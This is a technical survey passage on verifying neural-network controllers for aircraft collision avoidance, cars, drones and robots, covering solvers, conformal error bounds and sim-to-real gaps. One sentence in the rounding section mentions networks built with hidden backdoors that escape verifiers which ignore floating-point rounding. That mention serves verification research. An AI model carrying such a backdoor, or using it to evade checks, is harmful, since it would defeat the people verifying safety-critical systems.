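Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools have since solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including the five on which Reluplex timed out, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

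The three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, combine set propagation with case splitting. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, and it came second overall. NeuralSAT, which follows the design of SMT solvers more closely, solved 183 of the queries.

Larger networks are still difficult to verify. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool solved 160 of 200 queries, each about small changes to a single image.

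SobolBox, a black-box tool that spreads sample inputs evenly over the allowed set and then searches for extreme outputs, also took part. It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations and correctly labelled 115 of the 139 valid properties as safe. But its safe labels are based on the extremes it found, which may not be the true extremes, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound". On a set of image-generating networks, it received two penalties for incorrect results.

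### Exact arithmetic and the network that flies

Most proofs treat the network's values as exact real numbers, but an aircraft's computer rounds them. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, so the result depends on the order of operations. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that the standard file format for networks does not specify this order. They cite an algorithm that finds inputs for which the rounded network violates a property proved for the exact one. Other researchers have built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it ignores rounding.

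The solver may also introduce rounding errors. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, checked its accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps, and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee a correct result.

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network. The 2026 competition organisers did this in a fixed software environment and required the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output missed by at most 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

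Checking a proof takes more work. Some solvers output a proof that a smaller, separate program can check, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic slows the checker down. The competition does not require these proofs yet, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal. They would be useful because eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

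### VerticalCAS and ten successive advisories

The ACAS Xu requirements each concern a single network call, so proving them does not show that the aircraft avoid each other. VerticalCAS, a benchmark in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, adds the motion. Its nine networks have 100 neurons each, and the previous advisory determines which one runs. Every second, the network issues a new advisory about climbing or descending. The pilot responds with an acceleration a, and the intruder's relative altitude h and the aircraft's climb rate r change to

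h − r − a/2 and r + a.

The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. At each of the next ten seconds, the vertical distance must be more than 100 feet.

An SMT encoding would need ten copies of the network constraints, with 1,000 neurons in total, and further cases for the choice of advisory. Most advisories also leave the pilot three possible accelerations. A solver could treat each response as another "or", but there are up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences of responses.

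The tools in 2026 used set propagation instead and fixed one rule for how the pilot chooses an acceleration. Under the "middle" rule, the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and under the "worst" rule, the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

| Initial climb rate | Middle rule | Worst rule |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | verified | verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | verified | falsified |
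| −25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| −28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight results and needed less than 0.4 seconds for each. JuliaReach was run only on the middle rule and gave the same results.

Even the first row does not cover every pilot, because the response that looks worst now may not be the worst over ten seconds. A different response could lead the network to issue a different advisory later.

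We can learn little about the networks from the last two rows. The strongest acceleration any advisory allows is a third of gravity, or 10.7 ft/s². At −28.5 ft/s, an aircraft that pulled up this hard from the start would be only 93 to 97 feet from the intruder's altitude after two seconds. At −25.5 ft/s, it would be 99.5 feet away if it started at 129 feet. No advisory could have met the requirement from these states. Of the four climb rates, only −22.5 ft/s gives a result that depends on the pilot's rule.

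### Mixed-integer encodings

Mixed-integer programming replaces the "or" in each ReLU constraint with a variable z that must be 0 or 1. If M is at least as large as any value b can take, positive or negative, then f = ReLU(b) becomes

f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ b + M(1 − z), f ≤ M·z.

Setting z = 1 forces f = b, and setting z = 0 forces f = 0. The solver first allows fractional values of z, which gives an easy linear problem, and then splits on z = 0 and z = 1 where necessary. In the worst case, the number of linear problems therefore doubles with each neuron, as the number of cases does in SMT.

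The choice of M affects how much the solver has to split. The cart's first neuron has b between −1 and 1, so M = 1 is enough. With fractional z, the constraints then imply f ≤ 0.5(b + 1), the same upper line that CROWN used. With M = 100, they imply only f ≤ 0.5(b + 100), which is almost useless because f never exceeds 1.

Katz and colleagues used a very large M when they compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver. Gurobi solved three of the eight simpler queries within a second each but timed out whenever it had to split. A smaller M for each neuron might have improved Gurobi's results.

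VenMAS, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the tools for neural control systems, applies mixed-integer encodings to closed loops by repeating the network's constraints for every time step. For VerticalCAS, this would take 1,000 binary variables for the neurons alone.

### Barrier certificates checked by a solver

A proof about ten steps does not cover the eleventh. For the cart, however, checking one step is enough to cover unlimited time, because from any distance between 0 and 2 m, the next distance is between 0 and 1.5 m. This is inside the original range, so the cart never leaves that range.

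A barrier certificate is a function B that generalises this argument. For a system without random noise, B must be at most zero on every starting state and positive on every unsafe state, and no trajectory may pass from B ≤ 0 to B > 0. For the cart, B(x) = x(x − 2) works. In continuous time, the last condition holds if B decreases along every trajectory wherever B = 0.

Finding the certificate B is hard, but a solver can check a candidate. In 2018, Tuncali and colleagues used simulations to guess a certificate for a system with a neural controller, then used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, to prove that it was valid. The simulations only guide the search, so the proof also covers states that no simulation visited.

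Suppose all the cart simulations start between 0.4 and 2 m from the stop. After one step, every cart is between 0.2 and 1.5 m away, so a verifier might guess that carts never leave the range from 0.2 to 2 m. A solver could refute this with a cart at x = 0.3 m, which moves to 0.15 m, outside the range. The verifier could then extend the range down to zero, and the solver would prove the new guess.

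Rejecting a candidate certificate does not show that the system is unsafe, since another certificate may work. dReal may even reject a valid certificate. Its "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the constraints have no solution, but its other answer means only that they have one after a slight relaxation.

The 2026 network competition included 12 queries about learned safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each query combined the certificate, the controller and the system's dynamics in one network. Three tools, including NeuralSAT, solved all 12 and found that six certificates were valid and six were not. SobolBox found all six violations but could not verify any of the valid certificates.

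### Neural car control with KeYmaera X

A theorem prover can also reduce a question about safety over unlimited driving time to a question about one network call. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) first proves that a rule for the controller is safe, then checks whether a network follows it. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with differential equations.

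In the introductory example, a car at position p > 0 must keep p positive. It chooses a new velocity v at least once every T seconds. Each choice must satisfy p + Tv > 0, which keeps p positive until the next choice. By induction, the car is safe for any number of choices, and the proof holds for every value of T.

The remaining task is to show that the network's output v satisfies the rule for every p > 0. With T = 0.5, this is nearly the same as the cart's first query. The cart's network satisfies the rule for every p > 0, so the cart never reaches the stopping point, even if its updates come at irregular intervals of up to half a second.

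The full model has two cars in one lane of a motorway. The controlled car's reaction time and braking power may vary within limits, and the other car may change its acceleration at any time. Prebet and colleagues prove that cars following their rule never collide, however long the trip. The resulting conditions on the network are nonlinear, which ordinary network verifiers do not support, so Prebet and colleagues use their own tool, NCubeV.

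Their analysis of two trained networks found many counterexamples, which they see as a sign of problems in the training simulator. The simulator did not match the system's written specification.

If a network breaks the rule, engineers can still enforce the rule while the car drives by adding a monitor that checks each action and replaces unsafe ones. The monitor does not need the network's weights, so it also works with a black-box controller. The safety proof still depends on the equations for the cars.

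### Solvers compared with sampling

The proof of the third ACAS Xu requirement covers every input in a box, such as all distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. As with the docking problem, a random sample can miss failures in a small part of the box. A solver would find such a failure, but the input it returned might never occur in flight.

A sampling test doesn't require the network's weights or the equations of motion, so it can check for collisions directly even when the aircraft model is too complicated for an SMT solver.

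Either method can return a failing case that engineers can replay. The number of failures in a random sample also gives an estimate of how common they are, which a solver's counterexample does not. A sample without failures always gives a bound on the failure probability, but a solver that times out gives none.

An SMT proof can also take much longer when the input region is larger. Katz and colleagues tested how far the inputs to one ACAS Xu network could move from a fixed point without changing its advisory. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by up to 0.01, and about four hours when the limit was 0.1. A zero-failure test would need the same number of samples in both cases.

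## Surrogate models and camera-based systems that mix both kinds of method

Many systems have usable equations for only some of their parts. For example, an engineer may know exactly how a car moves but have no formula for what its camera will see. The verifier can then prove what it can from the equations and estimate the rest from samples. If any step of the argument is statistical, the conclusion is statistical too.

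### Reachability on a trained surrogate

Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, apply white-box reachability to a system with unknown equations. They train a neural network to imitate the system and analyse the network instead:

1. Draw starting states from D and simulate each for K time steps.
2. Train a ReLU network on some of the runs to predict the next state from the current one. Chain K copies, so that a starting state produces a whole predicted trajectory.
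3. Use set propagation to enclose every trajectory that the chained network predicts from the full set of starting states.
4. On held-out runs, measure the prediction error of each state variable at each time step, and bound it by split conformal prediction.
5. Widen the enclosure by these bounds.

The result is a tube around the system's trajectories. At two seconds, if the network predicts positions between 10 and 14 m and the error bound is 0.3 m, the tube extends from 9.7 to 14.3 m.

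Step 3 is a proof that covers every starting state. Step 4 is statistical, so the error bounds hold only for most runs, and the network may predict badly from a few starting states. Whenever the bounds hold, the true trajectory lies inside the tube, so the final guarantee covers most runs. It also assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the simulated ones.

With n state variables and K time steps, a run has n·K errors, and all of them must stay within their bounds. To keep the total error probability below ε by the union bound, the verifier gives each error a share of ε/(nK). The conformal rank for such a small share exists only if there are at least nK/ε − 1 calibration runs. These are the numbers for ε = 1%:

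| System | Errors per run | Runs needed | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 × 50 = 300 | 29,999 | 40,000 |
| Quadcopter with a neural controller | 12 × 50 = 600 | 59,999 | 40,000 |
| Laub-Loomis, a benchmark without a controller | 7 × 200 = 1,400 | 139,999 | 160,000 |

The quadcopter's sample is too small for the 1% that Hashemi and colleagues report. Even with the largest observed error as the bound for every variable and time step, the lowest figure that 40,000 runs can support is 600/40,001, or 1.5%. The paper's own formula for the minimum sample size requires about twice as many runs as the rank rule, and all three samples are too small by that formula.

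Training the surrogate took two to two and a half hours per system. Computing the enclosure and the error bounds took about 11 to 13 seconds for the first two systems and about three minutes for Laub-Loomis. Hashemi and colleagues plot the cruise-control tube against 100,000 further runs but do not report how many left it. Counting them would have been a holdout test, which can certify a finished tube with far fewer runs. If 299 fresh runs all stay inside, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of runs leave it.

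### PCA-DDReach

The union bound needs more calibration runs as each run gets longer. A 2024 version of the method replaced the n·K separate bounds with one bound on a single score per run, the largest of its weighted errors. The weights are fixed and make errors in metres and radians comparable. Bounding this score limits every error, so 99 calibration runs are enough for ε = 1%, however many time steps there are.

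Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025), in *PCA-DDReach*, keep the single score and make the tube narrower. The 2024 version widened the enclosure by a box centred on zero error, with its sides parallel to the state axes. Such a box is larger than necessary if the errors are correlated, for instance if the surrogate usually overestimates speed when it overestimates position. If two errors always lie in a rectangle 2 units long and 0.2 wide, turned by 45°, the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes has an area of 2.42, about six times the rectangle's 0.4.

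Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the errors vary most. The new method rotates the box to align with these directions and centres it on the average error. It computes the directions, centre and scales from the training runs, then calibrates on fresh runs, so the conformal proof still applies.

The second change replaces the single large surrogate network for the whole trajectory with separate small networks, each of which predicts one segment directly from the starting state. Errors no longer build up from step to step, the networks can train in parallel, and exact set propagation often becomes computationally feasible.

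| System | Time steps | Guarantee | Calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering quadcopter, 12 state variables | 100 | 99.99% | 20,000 |
| Quadcopter visiting several goals, 12 state variables | about 4,500 | 99.99% | 20,000 |
| Powertrain, 27 state variables | 4,000 | 95%, allowing for slightly changed noise | 10,000 |

For the hovering quadcopter, the union bound would have required about 12 million calibration runs, compared with 9,999 for the single score. This reduction comes from the 2024 version. The 2025 refinement produces narrower tubes, as a plot shows, but the paper doesn't give the percentage difference.

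It also makes longer runs feasible. For the second quadcopter, Hashemi and colleagues trained 451 networks, one for every tenth time step, and interpolated between their predictions for the other steps. Interpolation does not weaken the guarantee, because the calibration errors include those of the interpolated predictions. Set propagation took 0.03 seconds per time step, a little over two minutes in total.

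The 99.99% coverage is an average over calibration sets, as it was for the mountain car. With 20,000 runs, the rule uses the second-largest score, and the true coverage is below 99.99% for about 41% of calibration sets. A verifier would need at least 29,956 runs to guarantee 99.99% coverage with 95% confidence.

### Error probabilities that add up over time

A surrogate can learn trajectories because a state is a short list of numbers. A camera image contains far more numbers, and it depends on lighting, blur and reflections that no practical equation captures. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) mention training a second network to generate images, but note that verification tools are hard to scale to individual pixels and that such a network may not match the real world.

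They instead treat the camera and the perception network together as a black box that returns the true value plus an error:

true position → camera → image → perception network → estimated position = true position + error

If the verifier can bound the error, a reachability tool can analyse the rest of the loop from its equations without modelling any image.

The difficulty is that the controller uses many images in one run. Suppose it uses 90, and at each step the error stays within its bound with probability 99%. The union bound adds up the 1% chance of exceeding the bound at each of the 90 steps, so it guarantees only that at least 10% of runs stay within the bounds throughout. The true figure would be about 40% if the errors were independent, and 99% if the same runs exceeded the bound at every step. The union bound has to allow for the worst case, in which no run exceeds the bound at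 more than one step.

For a 95% guarantee over the whole run, the verifier must limit the error probability at each step to 5% divided by the 90 steps, or 0.056%. This requires at least 1,799 calibration runs, and with that few, the bound at each step is the largest error observed at that step. An hour of driving at ten images per second has 36,000 steps and would require about 720,000 calibration runs, each an hour long.

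Large error bounds also weaken the proof. The reachability tool must allow for an error as large as the bound at every step, in whichever direction does the most harm. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes how this uncertainty accumulates over long runs and can make the reachable set too large to be useful.

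Bounding the largest error over a whole run avoids the union bound, and 19 calibration runs are enough for a 95% guarantee. But if perception is poor in one place, the errors there determine the bound everywhere.

### Error bounds by region

Waite and colleagues compromise between these extremes by dividing the state space into M regions and recording the largest error in each region during each run. The union bound then has only M terms. With seven regions and a 95% guarantee for the whole run, each region's error bound may fail with probability at most 0.71%, for which 139 calibration runs are enough.

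Their test case is a mountain car with a camera. A convolutional network estimates the car's position from a simulated greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels, and a small neural controller chooses the thrust. The controller receives the true velocity, since a single image does not show speed.

The researchers simulated 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps. They used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the error bounds and 2,000 for testing. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, placed the boundaries between regions. It favoured small error bounds in the regions where the car spends the most time and in those it passes through early in the run, because early errors have longer to grow. The reachability tool Verisig then computed the car's possible positions, using the error bound of whichever region the car was in.

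With one error bound for the whole track, the reachable set was up to 0.939 wide, more than half of the track's length of 1.8. Using seven equal regions reduced the maximum width to 0.203. The next table compares regions chosen by the genetic algorithm with an earlier method whose error bound varies with time instead of position. Coverage is the share of test runs that stayed within the error bounds.

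| Error bounds | Greatest width | Verification time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three regions | 0.203 | 100 hours | 95.3% |
| Four regions | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| By time, tuned on 100 runs | 0.225 | 49 hours | 95.3% |
| By time, tuned on 200 runs | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

Waite and colleagues compared their method with the version tuned on 100 runs, which made their best set look about half as wide. Geng and colleagues also tried 200 tuning runs, and the advantage fell to 35%. The regions also slow the tool down, because it has to follow both cases separately whenever the reachable set crosses a boundary between two regions, and the number of cases grows with these crossings.

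Geng and colleagues added an option to divide the 5% unequally between regions, but it made almost no difference here. For seven regions, the total width over all time steps was 4.362 with unequal shares and 4.360 with equal shares.

The claim has a statistical part, that all errors stay within their bounds in 95% of runs, and a proved part, that the car stays inside the computed sets whenever the errors do. It assumes that the equations of motion are exact, the velocity reading is perfect, and the images in use resemble the calibration images. The calibration runs must also come from the same controller, since another controller would visit different states.

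The perception network was trained on images with varying contrast but no blur, and the researchers added blur to the images in all 4,000 runs. The test therefore shows that calibration can correct for a change that occurred after training. Calibration does not protect against changes that occur after it, such as a different kind of blur.

The 95% guarantee is for runs that start between −0.55 and −0.45, as the calibration runs did. The published widths are for starts between −0.51 and −0.49, a fifth of that range. All the bad runs could in principle start there, so the guarantee for these starts alone is only 75%.

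### ScenicProver

A car may have several sensors, a controller and brakes, with a different kind of evidence about each. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such evidence into one claim. Each component has a contract that states what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. The evidence for a contract can be a simulation test, a proof checked by the Lean 4 proof assistant, or an assumption supplied by the user.

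If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, then by the union bound both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their confidence levels multiply.

The main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that must stay more than 5 m behind the car in front. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera:

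| Part | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Within 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed |
| Laser | Within 0.1 m in clear weather | Assumed |
| Median filter | Returns the middle of three readings | Proved |
| Combined distance reading in all other conditions | Within 0.1 m | Tested, 197 failures in 3,643 runs |
| Safety filter | Commands full braking when the measured distance is too short | Proved |
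| Speedometer | Exact | Assumed |
| Brakes | Full braking lowers the speed by a fixed amount per step | Assumed, with probability 99% |

If two of three readings are within 0.1 m of the truth, so is the median, whatever the third reading is. The camera therefore needs no guarantee when the weather is clear and the car ahead is wide enough. These conditions hold in 35% of the scenes, so ScenicProver counts those scenes as passes and simulates only the other 65%. Another Lean proof shows that the contracts together imply the 5 m requirement, given limits on both cars' speeds and accelerations.

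After eight hours of simulation, the distance reading had a lower bound of 95.59%. Combined with the 99% for the brakes, this gives 94.59% for the whole car, at 99.8% confidence. Without the radar and laser guarantees, the same eight hours gave 91.55%. Vin and colleagues add that their method needed only 15 minutes to beat 91.55%.

The paper describes the 91.55% as the result of testing the whole system, but the detailed record in its appendix shows that this analysis also tested only the accuracy of the distance reading and assumed 99% for the brakes. A reading that is wrong by 0.2 m for a moment counts as a failure, even if the car keeps its distance. A whole-system test would count as failures only the runs in which the gap shrank to 5 m or less. With the same 3,594 valid runs, it could have 150 failures and still give a better bound than 94.59%.

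The two analyses also give different overall failure rates for the distance reading, 3.6% in the first and 6.1% in the second, and the difference is far too large to be sampling error. If the radar and laser met their guarantees in the simulator, all failures would occur in the other 65% of scenes, and the two estimates would match. The simulated sensors may break their guarantees in about 7% of the scenes where these should hold, in which case the 95.59% would be false for the simulated car. The two analyses may also have drawn their scenes differently.

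### A drone with the same simulation budget

The second example is a better comparison, because its baseline does test the whole system. A simulated drone flies along a wall in wind. It must stay more than 1 m from the wall and the floor, and move closer whenever it is far from either.

Vin and colleagues assume that both position sensors are accurate to 0.3 m in good satellite reception and light wind, and that the drone responds to its commands within stated limits in moderate wind. They use Lean proofs for the controllers and the median filter. Together, the assumptions and proofs cover 53% of the scenes. The researchers spent significant time writing the car's proofs by hand, while the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes, and Lean checks both sets in the same way.

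| Analysis | Simulated runs | Scenes counted as passes | Lower bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 1,752 | 1,752 | 99.61% |
| Proofs, assumptions and tests | 1,738 | 3,718 | 99.81% |

Neither analysis found a failure, so both bounds follow from the zero-failure formula. The proofs leave only about half of the scenes to test, which roughly halves the bound on the failure probability. A partial proof also lowered the bound in the spacecraft docking problem, where it covered a quarter of the initial set.

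The improvement depends on the manufacturer's 0.3 m guarantee. The combined analysis runs no simulations in good conditions, so it would not detect a sensor that exceeded 0.3 m there. The whole-system test samples those conditions too and does not need the guarantee.

Neither example contains a neural network. The car's camera stands in for a learned component, but in the simulation it returns the true distance plus a little random noise. The results therefore show how to combine evidence, but not how hard it would be to establish a contract for a real perception network. They also apply only to the simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the extension to real vehicles for future work.

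### When the learned part is a foundation model

Some newer systems use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many purposes. Some of these models, for example, interpret images and text together. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for such systems in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. Ruchkin also coauthored the two papers on perception bounds.

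They argue that verifiers should not try to prove an entire foundation model correct. Such models are large, random in their output and open-ended, and there is no precise statement of what it would mean for one to be correct. The agenda instead proposes to verify the parts around the model for which a precise requirement exists:

- **Interfaces and contracts.** A perception component might have to report each object's position with an error bound, and say "unknown" when the conditions for that bound do not hold. The agenda cites the regional perception bounds as an example.
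- **Symbolic world models.** These are explicit descriptions of the scene, such as a list of objects and their distances. A verifier can check rules about them, whereas it cannot easily check rules about pixels.
- **Transformations.** When software converts a network's output into such a description, a proof can show that it preserves positions, relations and uncertainty.
- **Generated code and specifications.** A foundation model may propose them, but an independent program, such as an SMT solver or proof assistant, has to check them. The drone's Lean proofs came about in this way.

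With contracts, engineers also do not have to verify the whole system again after updating the model, as long as the new version satisfies the same contracts. This matters for components that developers retrain often.

For the remaining risk, Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex architecture, an established design with two controllers. The learned controller is in control as long as a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. Otherwise, a simpler, verified controller takes over and, for example, brakes a car or makes a drone hover. The safety argument then requires the monitor to switch in time, but no proof about the learned controller.

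If the perception model misses a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same list of objects, the monitor will not trigger braking for that pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors carry over into the symbolic description, and that a monitor is only as valid as the representation it uses. Their proposal therefore still depends on a statistical claim about perception. For a position estimate, that claim can be an error bound in metres. For a model that describes whole scenes, the claim would also have to cover objects missing from the description, which a bound on position error does not cover.

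## A small racing car where the simulator and the track disagree

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car and then drove the real car down a hallway. The car, known as F1/10 or F1Tenth, senses the walls using a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The controller receives 21 of these distances ten times a second and outputs a steering angle. The throttle is constant, and the top speed is about 2.4 m/s.

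The model consists of standard equations for a car's motion and a trigonometric formula that gives each lidar reading from the car's position and heading. The car starts anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, which takes it round one right-angled turn. It must never come within 0.3 m of a wall.

Ivanov and colleagues trained twelve such controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3. Verisig, the set-propagation tool, proved the requirement for seven of them, ran out of time on four, and crashed on one. Each proof split the starting range into 40 to 100 pieces and took roughly 40 to 115 hours of processor time. About 10% of that time was spent on the neural network. The lidar model was harder to analyze because a beam may hit different walls depending on the car's position, and Verisig has to follow every case.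 A full scan has 1,081 beams, but Verisig could handle about 40.

### The physical runs

Each controller drove the car ten times in the unmodified hallway and ten times after the researchers covered most of the reflective surfaces. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 m away.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
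|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the unmodified hallway, the verified controllers crashed in 23 of 70 runs, and one controller crashed in all of its runs. If the model had been right, none of them could have crashed.

The simulator modeled the lidar incorrectly. When a real beam bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the same effect in real scans as apparent gaps in the surroundings. To test whether this explained the mismatch, Ivanov and colleagues removed five beams near the turn in their simulator. Four controllers then safely finished 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. In the real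 hallway, they had finished 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten.

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the surfaces are covered. Their table does not support this, because the verified controllers were safe in 91% of those runs and the others in 90%. The difficulty of the proof was more informative about how a controller drove. Verisig needed pieces as small as 0.2 cm to verify the two DDPG controllers, but 0.5 cm pieces were small enough for the five TD3 controllers, which coped much better with reflections. However, the training algorithm could explain both the difference in proof difficulty and the difference in driving.

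Black-box verification with the same simulator would have led to the same mistake. The proof rules out failure in every run of the model, so a sample of any size would have contained no failures. After 13.8 million simulated runs, a verifier could have bounded the controller's failure probability at one in a million with 99.9999% confidence, even though the controller crashed in all ten real runs.

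### Different θ, or a different trajectory from the same θ

A deployed system can differ from its model in two ways. First, θ, which here is the car's starting position, may follow a different distribution, for instance if people start the car closer to the wall than the simulations did. Second, the same θ may lead to a different trajectory, as it did in the hallway, where the sensor behaved differently than in simulation.

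Whether the error is in the simulator or in the distribution over θ depends on what θ contains. If θ also lists which beams fail, the simulator can reproduce the crashes, and the error is in the distribution, because the original simulations gave every beam failure a probability of zero.

If the verifier knows the new distribution, it can reweight the old runs by importance sampling, with the old distribution as the proposal. Suppose the braking car's speed, which was uniform between 15 and 22 m/s, will now be uniform between 18 and 22 m/s. Runs above 18 m/s get a weight of 7/4 and slower runs get zero, so the failure probability rises from 1.3% to 2.3%. Even without knowing which speeds fail, the verifier can multiply an old bound of 5% by the largest weight to get a new bound of 8.75%.

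A conformal interval can use the same weights. The verifier goes through the residuals from smallest to largest, adding up their weights instead of counting the residuals, until the sum reaches a share 1 − ε of the total weight, including the weight of the new run.

Reweighting cannot help with values of θ that the old distribution never produced, such as a speed of 25 m/s or a failed lidar beam.

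### When only the size of the shift is known

Robust conformal prediction needs only a limit τ on the distance between the old and new distributions. A common choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If the residual stays below d with probability 95% in simulation and the distance is at most 5%, it stays below d with probability at least 90% in deployment. To guarantee 1 − ε after the shift, the verifier therefore calibrates at 1 − ε + τ.

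Suppose a verifier has 199 calibration runs and wants 90% coverage. For the last column, suppose also that the residuals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 m.

| Distance τ | Calibration level | Rank of the residual used | Residual at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 180 | 0.23 m |
| 5% | 95% | 190 | 0.30 m |
| 9% | 99% | 198 | 0.46 m |
| 10% | 100% | none | infinite |

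If the surrogate's lowest prediction is 0.4 m, the region is safe for τ = 5% but unknown for τ = 9%. Once τ reaches ε, no finite interval is possible. The formula in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) includes a small extra correction, which raises each rank in this table by one.

They applied it to reachable tubes built from a surrogate network. After calibrating on one simulator, they tested on another with more noise. The last two columns show how often the surrogate's error stayed within its bound:

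| System | Limit τ | Promised coverage | Robust method | Ordinary conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, 1.8 times the noise variance | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, 2.2 times the noise variance | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Van der Pol oscillator, more noise | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The robust method met its guarantee each time, while the ordinary one fell short. For the quadcopter, though, both methods' tubes contained all 10,000 test runs, because propagating sets through the surrogate had already made the tubes wider than necessary.

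By the same reasoning, if the failure probability is at most ε in simulation, it is at most ε + τ in deployment. A bound of one in a million combined with a 5% shift becomes a bound of about 5%. If every simulated run is proved safe, the bound in deployment is τ. In the hallway, one controller crashed in all ten independent runs. Even after allowing for its being the worst of seven verified controllers, this implies a crash probability of at least 61% with 95% confidence. The crash probability in the model was zero, so τ, the distance between model and hallway, was at least 61%.

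### Subtracting a measured gap from the margin

If the same θ leads to a different trajectory, the verifier can measure how different. Suppose the real and simulated states are never more than Δ apart. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that

ρ_real(θ) ≥ ρ_sim(θ) − Δ,

with ρ measured as a distance to the nearest violation. If every simulated braking run stops at least 1.2 m short of the obstacle and Δ is 0.5 m, every real run stops at least 0.7 m short.

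Measuring Δ requires pairs of runs with the same θ, one simulated and one real. Suppose 59 random pairs never differ by more than 0.5 m. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 5% of new pairs differ by more than that. If the worst of 59 separate simulations stops 1.2 m short, the union bound implies with 90% confidence that at most 10% of real runs stop closer than 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 m.

But the same 59 real runs could have been a zero-failure test of the car itself, without a simulator. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with real trajectories could estimate the real risk from them. They add that pairing may be impossible on hardware, because θ includes the noise, which nobody can replay in a real hallway.

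The gap can also be far too large to give a useful bound. Cleaveland and colleagues measured it for the F1/10 car between two simulated lidars, one with dropped beams and one trained on real scans, using 5,000 paired runs per controller. For their best controller, the conditional value-at-risk at the 10% level was 0.08 with dropped beams. Adding 1.55 for the gap gave a bound of 1.63 for the other lidar, where the directly measured value was 0.10. The hallway is 1.5 m wide, so any required distance from the walls must be less than 0.75 m, and the car cannot fall short of it by more than that. The bounds for all six controllers exceeded 0.75 m. The gaps are probably so large because one car in a pair sometimes crashes while the other keeps driving.

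The paper's bounds for plain value-at-risk are also unproven, because the theorem requires that the risk of a sum never exceed the sum of the risks. Conditional value-at-risk meets this requirement, but plain value-at-risk does not. If 8% of simulated runs are bad and the gap between simulator and track is large in a different 8%, then 16% of real runs may be bad, even though neither problem alone affects the value-at-risk at the 10% level.

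A measured gap is useful when engineers can reuse it for new controllers. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap on hardware, added it to the model as an uncertainty, then used that model to design and verify controllers in simulation. They demonstrated this on wheeled robots and a four-legged one. The measured gap must still hold in the states the new controller reaches. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) points out that each observed transition reveals the model's error only at that state and command. Its method does not certify a plan that leaves the region supported by the data.

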